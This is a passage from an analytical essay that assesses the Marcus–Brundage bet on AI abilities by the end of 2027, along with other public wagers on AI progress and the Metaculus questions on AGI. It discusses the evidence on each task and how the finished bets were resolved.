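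A panel could very cheaply settle whether AI can do this task. It could take a novel published that week, turn off the AI's internet access, have a few readers write questions about what the text implies, and mix the AI's answers with human ones before grading.

Films are harder to judge. The AI has to combine pictures, speech and music over about two hours, and it has to recognize what is funny. A system that works mainly from the dialogue could follow most plots and give sensible answers about the characters' motives, but it would miss a visual joke, such as a man saying he is calm while his sleeve is on fire.

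AI's trouble making films is weak evidence about whether it can follow them, since most people who can follow a film couldn't make one. In August, Planned Obsolescence looked for a coherent four-minute short film made by AI from a one-paragraph prompt and found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. Better evidence would come from playing a new comedy to an audience and to an AI, then comparing the moments when the audience laughed with those the AI marked as funny. Until a panel sees evidence of this kind, the film task is arguable, though it would be surprising if AI were much worse at films than at novels by the end of 2027.

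### Obituaries and legal briefs

Both of these tasks require good writing with nothing made up, and they need it from the same document.

Small error rates add up quickly in an obituary. Suppose one contains 60 checkable facts, such as dates, places, jobs and relatives. If an AI gets each fact right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 55% of its obituaries will be free of mistakes. At 99.9% accuracy, 94% will be. An AI can lower its error rate by checking each sentence against its sources. Also, only "obvious" hallucinations count under the bet, so a wrong middle initial might not matter, though an invented marriage would.

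The amendment about matching *New York Times* obituaries probably makes the prose the harder half of the task. A good obituary picks the two or three episodes that explain a life, and models tend to be weak at choosing them. In *AI #190*, an October 2026 issue of the newsletter, thezvi still lists writing among the things AI isn't much use for, commenting that it "still needs work". But the obituaries only have to match those in a daily newspaper, and an AI with good sources would have plenty of examples to learn from.

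In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had invented, and courts have found many more invented cases since. We can't calculate an error rate for this task from these filings, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs contained no invented cases. The lawyers who get caught are also likely to be the ones who used a basic chatbot and didn't check what it wrote.

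The bet is about what the best system could do, and that system should be able to solve the problem of invented cases. Software can search a legal database for every citation in a draft and send back any it can't find.

A real case cited for something the court never held is harder to catch than a hallucinated one. The bet's wording bans only hallucinated cases, but a brief that misuses its main precedent isn't "cogent", and opposing counsel would point this out. Someone also has to judge whether the briefs are persuasive, ideally lawyers who don't know which ones an AI wrote. Of the six arguable tasks, Brundage probably has the strongest argument on this one.

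### Books and screenplays

Story-driven games are a related form, and in January Planned Obsolescence published two forecasts about what AI could produce in that form from a one-paragraph prompt. The easier target was a simple choose-your-own-adventure game with two hours of play, about as good as the trashiest ones people buy. The harder target was a text adventure or visual novel at least as good as well-regarded examples. By August, AI clearly hadn't managed the harder one. It had probably managed the easier one, although the games on sale most likely involved more human work than a single prompt.

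So AI could produce hours of story that somebody would pay for, but not of the quality a demanding reader would recommend. The standard for a Pulitzer is much higher than that reader's.

Models are also weak at plainer writing. When the blog's author suggested that AI could now produce a paper for a top mathematics journal, several people replied, without disputing the mathematics, that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write one. The task requires a prize-winning work of non-fiction as well as a novel, and if models have trouble with twenty pages of exposition, they seem unlikely to manage the non-fiction.

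thezvi dismissed the Commonwealth prize for literature as "slop", the usual insult for careless AI text. If AI writing did get past the judges, that supports Brundage, because a blind test would more or less require fooling expert readers. But a single entry can be the best of many attempts, a person may have chosen and edited it, and a short piece doesn't have to stay coherent for 300 pages. The result may also show only that the judges were careless.

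Progress here is likely to be slower than in code. Redwood Research argues that AI has poor taste and judgment in many fields, especially where training by trial and error is difficult, and that both are improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. The skeptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still be unable to write clever prose or tell original jokes at the end of 2027. AI would need to do both to write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, as this task requires.

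### Scientific discoveries

Of the three prize-level tasks, AI is most likely to do this one first, and Brundage can't win unless AI does at least one of them. The best evidence comes from mathematics.

thezvi called OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem the first truly impressive mathematical result to come from an AI. The problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The 722 manuscripts that followed in October came from the same model. They include work on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects, according to The Next Web's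 *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

This is far more than OpenAI predicted in 2025. Taylor recorded that the company expected AI to make only "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 or later.

A panel might still not accept it. OpenAI itself warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and experts will need time to check them, possibly a lot of time for the most important ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before it awards a Millennium Prize. A panel that waited that long on a result from September 2026 would not decide before the bet's deadline.

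There is also no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but "Nobel-caliber" presumably describes the level of achievement and not the subject, so a great theorem could count. However, the bet requires "scientific discoveries", and a strict judge might not accept a proof as one.

"Paradigm-shifting" may be a harder condition to meet. Humans posed the unit distance problem and the Hodge conjecture long ago, so an AI that solves them hasn't posed a new problem itself. Taylor quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as proposing a test for AGI in which an AI must come up with a new Riemann hypothesis of its own. In 2025 he thought this was probably three to five years away. A solution can also change a field by introducing a new method, though mathematicians usually learn this only after trying the method on other problems.

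The year's best-known claim outside mathematics came in September, when Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Even by Anthropic's account, Claude only helped, so the discovery was not made with "little or no human involvement".

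So one could argue from mathematics alone that AI can do the discovery task. Brundage will have a good case if the Navier–Stokes result holds up and the model found it without much help.

### Why Marcus counts zero

A generous judge who accepted all six arguable tasks would count eight and give Brundage the win. Marcus counts approximately zero. The counts differ so much mainly because the first is based on what AI can do at its best and the second on what people can rely on it to do.

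Marcus had already set reliability as the standard in his forecast for 2025, when he said it wouldn't shock him if AI reliably solved none of the tasks. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus explain this standard in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that high scores on particular tasks, even correct solutions to open mathematical problems, aren't enough to show general intelligence. They argue that an AI must also cope with unfamiliar situations and avoid systematic failures.

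That is a reasonable view about AGI, but it's a poor guide to the bet. Marcus and Brundage agreed on a list of tasks and a rule about feasibility, and under that rule a system that formalizes proofs gets credit for it whether or not it is generally intelligent. The requirement that the ten tasks not go to ten separate systems adds some generality, but current models should meet it fairly easily, because the same few families of models produced almost all of the results above.

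Marcus has a stronger case on the novel and code tasks, whose wording includes reliability. He also wrote before some of the best evidence was available. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores came out the day after his post, and OpenAI's manuscripts came out a month later. His remark was one line in an article about Elon Musk, so he probably hadn't checked all ten tasks carefully.

A smaller version of the same disagreement came up over a Planned Obsolescence forecast that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. The author asked two AI models whether this had happened yet. Fable answered that it probably had, but that nobody had documented it, and OpenAI's Sol answered that it probably hadn't. The author leaned toward Sol's answer but settled on "unclear", because an AI might manage the party if somebody spent more on the setup than a birthday party is worth. The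 bet's terms allow that spending, up to about $1 million, so a judge who looks only for tasks that AI has visibly done will count fewer than the terms call for.

The bet also covers any AI system that "exists", which would include unreleased ones like the model behind OpenAI's manuscripts. This wording favors Brundage, but a panel may hesitate to credit a system that it can't test and whose maker chose which results to publish.

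Eight out of ten is still a very optimistic reading. If the panel had a 50% chance of ruling for Brundage on each of the six arguable tasks, independently of the others, he would get all six only 1.6% of the time. His real chance would be higher, because the same panel would rule on all six. But AI improving in 2027 is still a better hope for him than lenient judging.

### Forecasts of who wins

Metaculus forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning in January 2025, but they were confident about easier versions of the challenge. They put a 96% chance on AI achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed feats before 2030. Those feats are apparently the five in his 2022 letter to Musk.

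These numbers all predate the results of 2026, and forecasters have probably been too cautious about the period since. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared various groups' forecasts with the 18 months up to October 2026. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Planned Obsolescence similarly found AI reaching its milestones 30% to 50% faster than it had predicted in January. It warned that it had chosen those milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI as well. "Oscar-caliber" is hard to specify, so AI may not beat forecasts on that task by as much.

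Taylor found the opposite error in public predictions about 2025, most of which overestimated AI. Both findings can be true, because people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to announce a prediction, while a survey also reaches everyone else. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A delay like that could easily make Brundage lose the bet, though it would barely matter in most arguments about AI.

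Forecasts of AI's abilities at the end of 2027 rose sharply in November 2026, after METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded by giving a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. An AI like that should be able to do at least eight of the ten tasks, so the group's figures imply that Brundage has roughly at least that chance of winning.

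He could also win with a less capable AI, but he'd have to do so often. If the top figure, 65%, is right and he wins whenever AI matches top experts, he must also win about 74% of the time when it falls short to reach the 91% he needs to break even. If 35% is right, he must win 86% of the remaining cases. Even some of the most aggressive forecasts therefore don't clearly justify the odds he accepted.

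Other writers think those forecasts are too aggressive. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. Tadepalli's objection in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) applies directly to the bet. He argues that METR's evidence is about AI research and doesn't show that an AI which excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect, and he finds it plausible that "fuzzy" tasks will hold AI back.

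Writing books and screenplays is among the fuzziest of the tasks. If Tadepalli is right, faster AI research will mostly help Brundage with code, games and proofs, where he is already doing well, and he will need the discovery task and all seven tasks that don't require prize-level work. Getting all eight is possible and considerably more likely than it looked in January 2025, so 17% now seems too low. But a single strict ruling against him on an obituary or a bug would lose him the bet.

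## What other bets have been made, and how did the finished ones end?

At least four bets about AI progress have ended, and the side that expected more from AI won each one. These bets were about benchmark scores, image prompts, a mathematics paper and company revenues, not AGI itself. Other bets are still open, and the largest sums were in offers that nobody accepted.

| Sides | Made | Stakes | What it turns on | State in November 2026 |
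|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus to Elon Musk | 2022 | $100,000, later $500,000 | AI doing three of five tasks in 2029 | No reply |
| Gary Marcus to Elon Musk | April 2024 | $1 million, later $10 million | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No reply |
| Gary Marcus to Elon Musk | September 2026 | $1 million | AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | No reply |
| Freddie deBoer to Scott Alexander | February 2026 | $5,000 | 17 economic indicators in February 2029 | Not taken up |
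| William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho | August 2026 | $60,000 against $240,000 | US growth of 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | Open |
| David Manheim against Vasco Grilo | May 2025 | $1,000 against $2,000 | US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | Open |
| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu against two takers | 2022 | Even odds | Two of seven AI milestones by January 2026 | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded |
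| Scott Alexander against Vitor | June 2022 | $100 | Three of five image prompts by June 2025 | Alexander won |
| Tamay Besiroglu against Daniel Litt | March 2025 | 3:1 odds | AI writing a top mathematics paper by 2030 | Litt conceded |
| Marcus Abramovitch against Remmelt | Spring 2025 | $25,000 against $5,000 | An AI market crash by the end of 2026 | Abramovitch won |

### Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk

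Gary Marcus has tried three times to get Elon Musk to bet on when AGI will arrive. He first tried after Musk suggested in a May 2022 tweet that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI wouldn't pass three of five tests in 2029. He later reused four of them, the film, novel, code and proof tasks, in his bet with Brundage. The fifth required an AI to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

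Within days, the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa matched the $100,000 and other experts raised the total to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recount in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet online beside Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor on the Turing test, but Musk didn't reply to the challenge. Ben Goertzel, who had worked on building AGI for decades, thought that passing the tests would be real progress. Shane Legg, who was also trying to build AGI, told Marcus he was happy with his definition of it.

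If Musk had accepted, he might be the favorite now. AI can probably answer questions about a new novel and formalize most proofs, so he would need only one more task out of films, code and cooking, with about three years left. But the terms are stricter than Brundage's on proofs and on using a single system. Marcus and Musk would also have had to agree on a judge, since Marcus left the ground rules for later. According to the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's page *Gary Marcus*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, remarked at the time that people arguing about AGI have to reinvent its definition every time.

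The second offer came in April 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that he offered to bet $1 million against this, and that an investor, Damion Hankejh, proposed raising the stakes to $10 million. Marcus admitted that he wouldn't take the bet if he were Musk, and traders on a prediction market put the chance that Musk would refuse at 93%. The Wall Street Journal asked Musk's staff about the offer and got no answer. When Musk again predicted that October that AI would be able to do anything a human can, possibly within a year or two, Marcus said his $1 million offer still stood, according to Mind Matters.

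Musk would almost certainly have lost that bet, because a single counterexample would have been enough and AI at the end of 2025 couldn't write a prize-worthy novel.

On 31 August 2026 Musk made a similar prediction with a later date, writing that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus again offered a million dollars, and Musk again didn't respond. This claim is easier to defend than the one from 2024 because "digital" excludes robots, but it would still include Pulitzer-caliber books.

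Musk and Marcus now also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Two days later Musk declared that superintelligence had undeniably arrived, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that cars still can't drive themselves in all conditions. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it didn't mean AGI had arrived, because Alpöge had guided the work over several months.

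So even if Musk accepted the latest offer, the two men would need a judge they both trusted to settle the bet, and none of the three offers led to agreement on one.

### Freddie deBoer's wager on a normal economy

Freddie deBoer, a writer who thinks most AI forecasts are wildly exaggerated, wanted to avoid arguments about what AI is. In February 2026 he offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years, payable on 14 February 2029, according to a passage a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was an obvious opponent because he had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years.

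deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, complains that commentators accept predictions of upheaval without material evidence, and argues that the burden of proof belongs to whoever makes the extraordinary claim. He chose the economy because its statistics are more or less objective. "AGI" and "the Singularity", he says in a passage that Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes, have no scientific definition and let people move the goalposts forever.

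DeBoer set 17 conditions and wins only if all of them hold on the settlement date. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them in full.

| Area | What must be true for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labor force; no BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Output | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; labor productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year and 20% over the three years |
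| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2% to 35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment in professional and business services is down by at most 35%; combined employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers is down by at most 45%; the median real wage in computer and mathematical occupations is down by at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school |
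| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has fallen by no more than 40% relative to the mean |

These limits are very wide. The economy could grow by 10.5% a year for three years and stay within the GDP range, although it would probably break the productivity limit sooner. One trader on Manifold objected that growth just below deBoer's limit would be unprecedented and support Alexander's view of AI, but deBoer would still win.

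The wide limits have a good reason, however. DeBoer's conditions don't require anyone to decide whether AI caused a change, so a war or a financial crisis could make him lose the bet, and wide limits make that unlikely. Even the 14.8% unemployment of April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, would have been within the limit. Alexander took the opposite approach in his own Manifold market, *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line*. It resolves yes if US output, unemployment or productivity visibly departs from trend by 2028 in a way that most economists attribute to AI. Much smaller changes could count, but Alexander has to resolve the market on his impression of what economists think.

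Traders gave deBoer only about a 60% chance of satisfying all 17 conditions, which is surprising given such wide limits. Much of the doubt comes from the phrase "BLS occupational category". On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, where traders bet on each condition separately, they gave only a 71% chance that no such category would lose half its jobs. They gave the productivity condition 78% and the GDP condition 86%.

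DeBoer didn't define "category". The official classification has 23 major groups, such as healthcare support, and 867 detailed occupations, such as interpreters and translators. One trader assumed he meant the major groups, and another replied that the BLS manual uses the word for something narrower. Suppose each category has a one in a thousand chance of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the rest. With 23 categories, deBoer has about a 2% chance of losing on this condition. With 867, he has about a 58% chance:

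1 − 0.999⁸⁶⁷ ≈ 0.58

The true chance for each occupation is unknown, and noisy employment estimates for small occupations make a false alarm more likely. Official statistics also don't prevent disputes about wording. If Alexander had accepted, the two of them might have argued in 2029 about whether the disappearance of some small occupation counted as economic disruption.

According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked at three years and proposed ten. The details may be wrong, because the digest summarizes deBoer's version of events and also gives US unemployment in the 2008 crisis as 15%, when it peaked at 10%.

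A ten-year bet would make sense for someone with Alexander's views. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten about AGI by 2027, one participant notes that replacing half of all jobs in ten years means an average of 5% a year, but expects a few early adopters at first and faster change later. If the share of jobs lost doubled every year and reached 50% in year ten, it would be about 0.4% in year three. Someone could therefore expect AGI in 2027 and still expect deBoer to win in 2029.

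The dates make this worse because the government publishes figures on income and inequality many months after the year they describe, so some of the numbers available in February 2029 would be for 2027. DeBoer's bet would be a fair test of the claim that AI is about to upend the economy, but a weak one of whether AGI is near.

### The $300,000 bet on growth

The most carefully written of these bets also uses official statistics. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether AI will cause explosive growth in the United States. Moll organized the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The five agreed on the main points on X over two days, and the terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

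The money is in three separate bets, all at the same odds. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The fast-growth side staked $60,000 of the $300,000 total, so it breaks even at a 20% chance of winning. Unlike Brundage, who needs a 91% chance, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen can think explosive growth is unlikely and still consider their bets good.

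They win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033,

real GDP per person ≥ 1.15 × the previous peak

where the previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter up to a year earlier. The numbers come from one named series of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that measures US output. For comparison, US output per person usually grows by about 2% a year.

Under the peak clause, a rebound from a recession doesn't count as growth. In the second quarter of 2021, US output was about 12% higher than a year before, but mostly because the earlier quarter was the bottom of the pandemic slump. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 85 and then returns to 100 within a year. That 18% rise, rounded up slightly, wouldn't count because output per person is no higher than its old peak. To win, the fast-growth side would need it to reach 115. If there is no recession, the previous peak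 is the figure from a year earlier, and the clause makes no difference.

MacAskill proposed the clause about population, which defines "per capita" as per human, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. This protects his side of the bet, because counting as many AI workers as there are people would halve measured output per person and could make an enormous boom look like a depression in the statistics.

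BEA revises its estimates, publishing the first about a month after a quarter ends and the second and third over the next two months. The fast-growth side wins as soon as any release shows a qualifying quarter. But if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5% over the previous peak, the bettors wait for the third estimate for that quarter and use that. Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet.

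This rule can still produce the wrong result. If the first estimate is 15.6%, MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen win immediately, even if BEA later lowers it to 14.9%. If the first estimate for the last quarter of 2033 is 14.4%, they lose, even if BEA later raises it to 15.1%. Neither outcome is likely in normal times, because BEA typically changes its estimate of the level of output by much less than half a percentage point between the first and third estimates. Revisions might be larger in an economy growing seven times as fast as usual, but the bettors know in advance which number will decide the bet.

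If the result is ambiguous, for instance because BEA abandons the series, a neutral arbiter will decide, but the bettors haven't chosen one yet. Nobody has put the money aside, so payment depends on each bettor's honor and reputation. The stakes rise with inflation, which matters because the bet could run for over seven years. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or related risks.

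### Unemployment in 2027

Vasco Grilo and David Manheim made a simpler bet of the same kind (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*). If the average of the monthly US unemployment rates in 2027 is above 8%, Grilo donates $2,000 to an organization or fund of Manheim's choice. Otherwise, Manheim donates $1,000 to one of Grilo's choice. Manheim breaks even if the chance of unemployment averaging above 8% is one in three.

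Before betting, Grilo and Manheim discussed their forecasts for the 2027 unemployment rate. Grilo's median was about 4%, close to the 2024 figure, while Manheim's was above 6%, partly because he expected AI to automate work. The bet should be easy to settle in January 2028. The most likely complication is missing data. October 2025 has no unemployment rate because a government shutdown stopped the BLS from collecting that month's household survey. If that happened in 2027, the two bettors, with $3,000 at stake between them, would presumably average the other eleven months, and the gap would matter only if the result was very close to 8%.

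### Barnett and Besiroglu bet against short timelines

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who both work on forecasting AI, thought that many people on the forum LessWrong expected AGI too soon. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen before 1 January 2026. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists them:

1. AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.
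2. An AI lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent.
3. AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
4. AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.
5. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, under the rules of a challenge for AI systems.
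6. A robot reliably washes dishes, takes them out of a dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet, without breaking any and at close to human speed.
7. Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people took the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Both conceded before the deadline and before two of the conditions had clearly been met. In a comment on Manifold before he conceded, Barnett wrote that his timelines had been too long, that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that he hadn't noticed existing trends would reach them in time unless progress slowed down a lot.

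The structure of the bet made this mistake expensive. If each of the seven events had the same chance *p* of happening, independently of the others, Barnett and Besiroglu would win with probability

(1 − *p*)⁷ + 7*p*(1 − *p*)⁶

This falls to 50% when *p* is 23%. So they could have thought each milestone quite unlikely and still had the worse side of a bet at even odds. Brundage has the opposite problem, because he needs eight successes out of ten.

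Four of the seven conditions were about test scores or competitions, and meeting any two of the seven was enough to decide the bet. By the deadline, AI companies had reported scores above 90% on MATH problems, and models from two companies had reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 Olympiad problems. No robot could reliably do the dishes at close to human speed. That condition was the closest to ordinary human competence, but it didn't affect the result because the benchmark conditions had already made the bet hopeless for the side betting against them.

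Barnett and Besiroglu conceded when they no longer believed they would win in any reasonable sense, though they could have spent 2025 arguing about two details. The Olympiad challenge had asked for formal proofs, and the gold-level models wrote ordinary ones. Researchers also later found errors in more than half of the MMLU virology questions they examined, so even a perfect model might have failed to get above 80% on "all tasks".

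Barnett also changed his mind about how soon AGI would arrive, though the bet hadn't settled that question. AGI had not arrived in 2023, and someone could lose the bet and still be right to expect AGI to take decades. But Barnett had good reason to reconsider, since he had chosen the milestones himself and they were arriving faster than he expected. He has also bet on the other side, against the economist Bryan Caplan, who bet that AI wouldn't be able to do well on Caplan's exams by 2029. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning.

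### Scott Alexander claimed victory too early

Scott Alexander's $100 bet with Vitor, a commenter on his blog, is the best example of a disputed ending. In June 2022 the leading image generators could draw almost anything, but they often mixed up which object had which feature. A generator asked for a cat in a top hat and a man looking at it might put the hat on the man. Alexander expected larger models to fix this soon, while Vitor thought the mistakes came from a deeper lack of understanding.

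They agreed on five prompts of this kind, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, an AI got every detail right in at least one of the ten images for three of the five prompts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

In September 2022, after three months, Alexander announced that he had won. A reader with access to Google's Imagen had run the prompts for him, replacing the humans with robots because Google didn't let the model draw people. Vitor and many other readers disagreed. Some thought the change to the prompts mattered, and others argued about whether particular details in the pictures were right. Alexander withdrew the claim.

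He announced his win again in July 2025, using pictures from OpenAI's latest image generator that left little room for dispute. The phrase "correct in every particular" had not changed, and it had caused disagreement only while the images were borderline.

The test was also easier than it sounds. With ten tries per prompt, and assuming the tries were independent, a generator that got each image right only 7% of the time would have had about a 52% chance of producing at least one correct image for a prompt, and a slightly better than even chance of succeeding on at least three of the five prompts. Such a generator would hardly have refuted Vitor's deeper claim that AI didn't understand what it was drawing. The 2025 models were far better than that, but the bet still tested only their pictures.

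### Daniel Litt conceded to Besiroglu

Besiroglu did better after he changed sides. In March 2025 he bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at 3:1 odds, that by 2030 AI would be able to write a mathematics paper as good as the best human ones at a comparable cost. Litt had started the discussion that led to the bet by mocking predictions that AI would be better than people at everything. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August 2026 that Litt had conceded.

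Litt conceded to Besiroglu more than three years before the deadline, although he was supposed to judge the quality of the papers himself. Letting the person who would have to pay decide the bet would normally be a terrible arrangement for Besiroglu. It worked because Litt cares more about his reputation as an honest judge of mathematics than about the stake. A bettor whose career depended on AI failing might have found a reason to wait until 2030.

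### The AI market didn't crash

*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a different disagreement, between Remmelt, a critic of the AI companies who posts under his first name, and Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than forecasts of AGI in 2027 suggest. Remmelt thought the companies were burning too much cash to survive, while Abramovitch thought their customers would keep paying.

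Remmelt would win $25,000 if at least two of these three things happened by the end of 2026, and pay $5,000 otherwise:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's revenue from data centers is below $8.5 billion in any quarter.

Remmelt needed a 16.7% chance of winning to break even. He first put his chances at about a quarter, which implied an expected gain of $2,500. He later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which implied an expected loss of $1,250, but said he would honor the bet. Abramovitch gave him about a 4% chance, mostly because one of the companies might collapse from fraud or internal turmoil.

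The result was clear by early 2026. OpenAI had reportedly taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times its threshold, and Anthropic had easily passed its threshold too. Both companies were growing so quickly that they had probably cleared their 2026 thresholds by the end of February. Nvidia alone could not have won the bet for Remmelt. Abramovitch asked for his money with most of the year left.

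The bettors liked these criteria because they considered the companies' revenues public and easy to verify. That was only partly true, since OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and most of the figures came from company statements or press reports. Even rough figures were enough, though, because revenue was eight times the threshold. A closer threshold, such as $13 billion, could have led to a long argument about accounting.

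The criteria were a much worse test of what Remmelt believed. He expected a crash by 2029 and thought it would most likely come from investors, while subscription revenue could largely hold up. He wanted to measure venture capital deals and Anthropic's valuation, but the two couldn't agree on how. Abramovitch didn't want interest rates, tariffs or a general fall in the stock market to decide the bet. He suggested counting AI companies among the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, but Remmelt thought Y Combinator would be among the last investors to lose faith. Remmelt also worried that Anthropic's executives would avoid selling shares at a lower price unless they had to.

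The bet used revenue as a compromise measure, which Remmelt accepted partly because he was asking for long odds. This meant he could lose the bet in early 2026 and still be right about a crash in 2028. Even investors abandoning AI during 2026 would not have helped him if customers had kept paying.

### Why the finished bets favor AI

People who expect a lot from AI won all four finished bets, but that doesn't show they are usually right. Skeptics usually can't win until the deadline, and most deadlines haven't passed, so the finished bets are disproportionately ones that skeptics lost. If Musk had taken the bet on the end of 2025, the record would include at least one large win for the skeptics.

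The Abramovitch bet is a partial exception, because the critic of AI was the one who needed something dramatic to happen. It is also the weakest evidence of the four about AI's abilities. In each of the other three, the skeptics had plenty of time left or had chosen much of the test themselves. Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt all conceded years early, which suggests that thoughtful skeptics have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at things that are easy to test.

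All three also ended the argument voluntarily, which they could do because they saw the bets mainly as a way to find out who was right. Marcus and Brundage can't count on the same, because each has a well-known public position and so has little reason to concede a borderline case before the judges rule.

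## What would settle the two Metaculus questions on AGI?

Metaculus has two well-known questions about when AGI will arrive. Question 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020. Question 5121, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August and sets harder tests. Nobody can concede a Metaculus question as Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt conceded their bets, so each question stays open until somebody shows that an AI has met the criteria.

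AI may already be good enough to settle the older question. The main obstacle seems to be that nobody has a reason to run the tests.

### Four tests for one system

Question 3479 had a bolder title at first. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* defined AGI as a single unified software system that could do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

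1. Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd sentences, which test common sense.
3. Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

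Metaculus later replaced "Artificial General Intelligence" with "weakly general AI" in the title, and with plain "AI system" in the definition.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, claimed that only the Atari game remained. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd sentences and GPT-4 with the SAT. But the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria, and he named three. Each of the three results also has its own problem.

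### The Turing test

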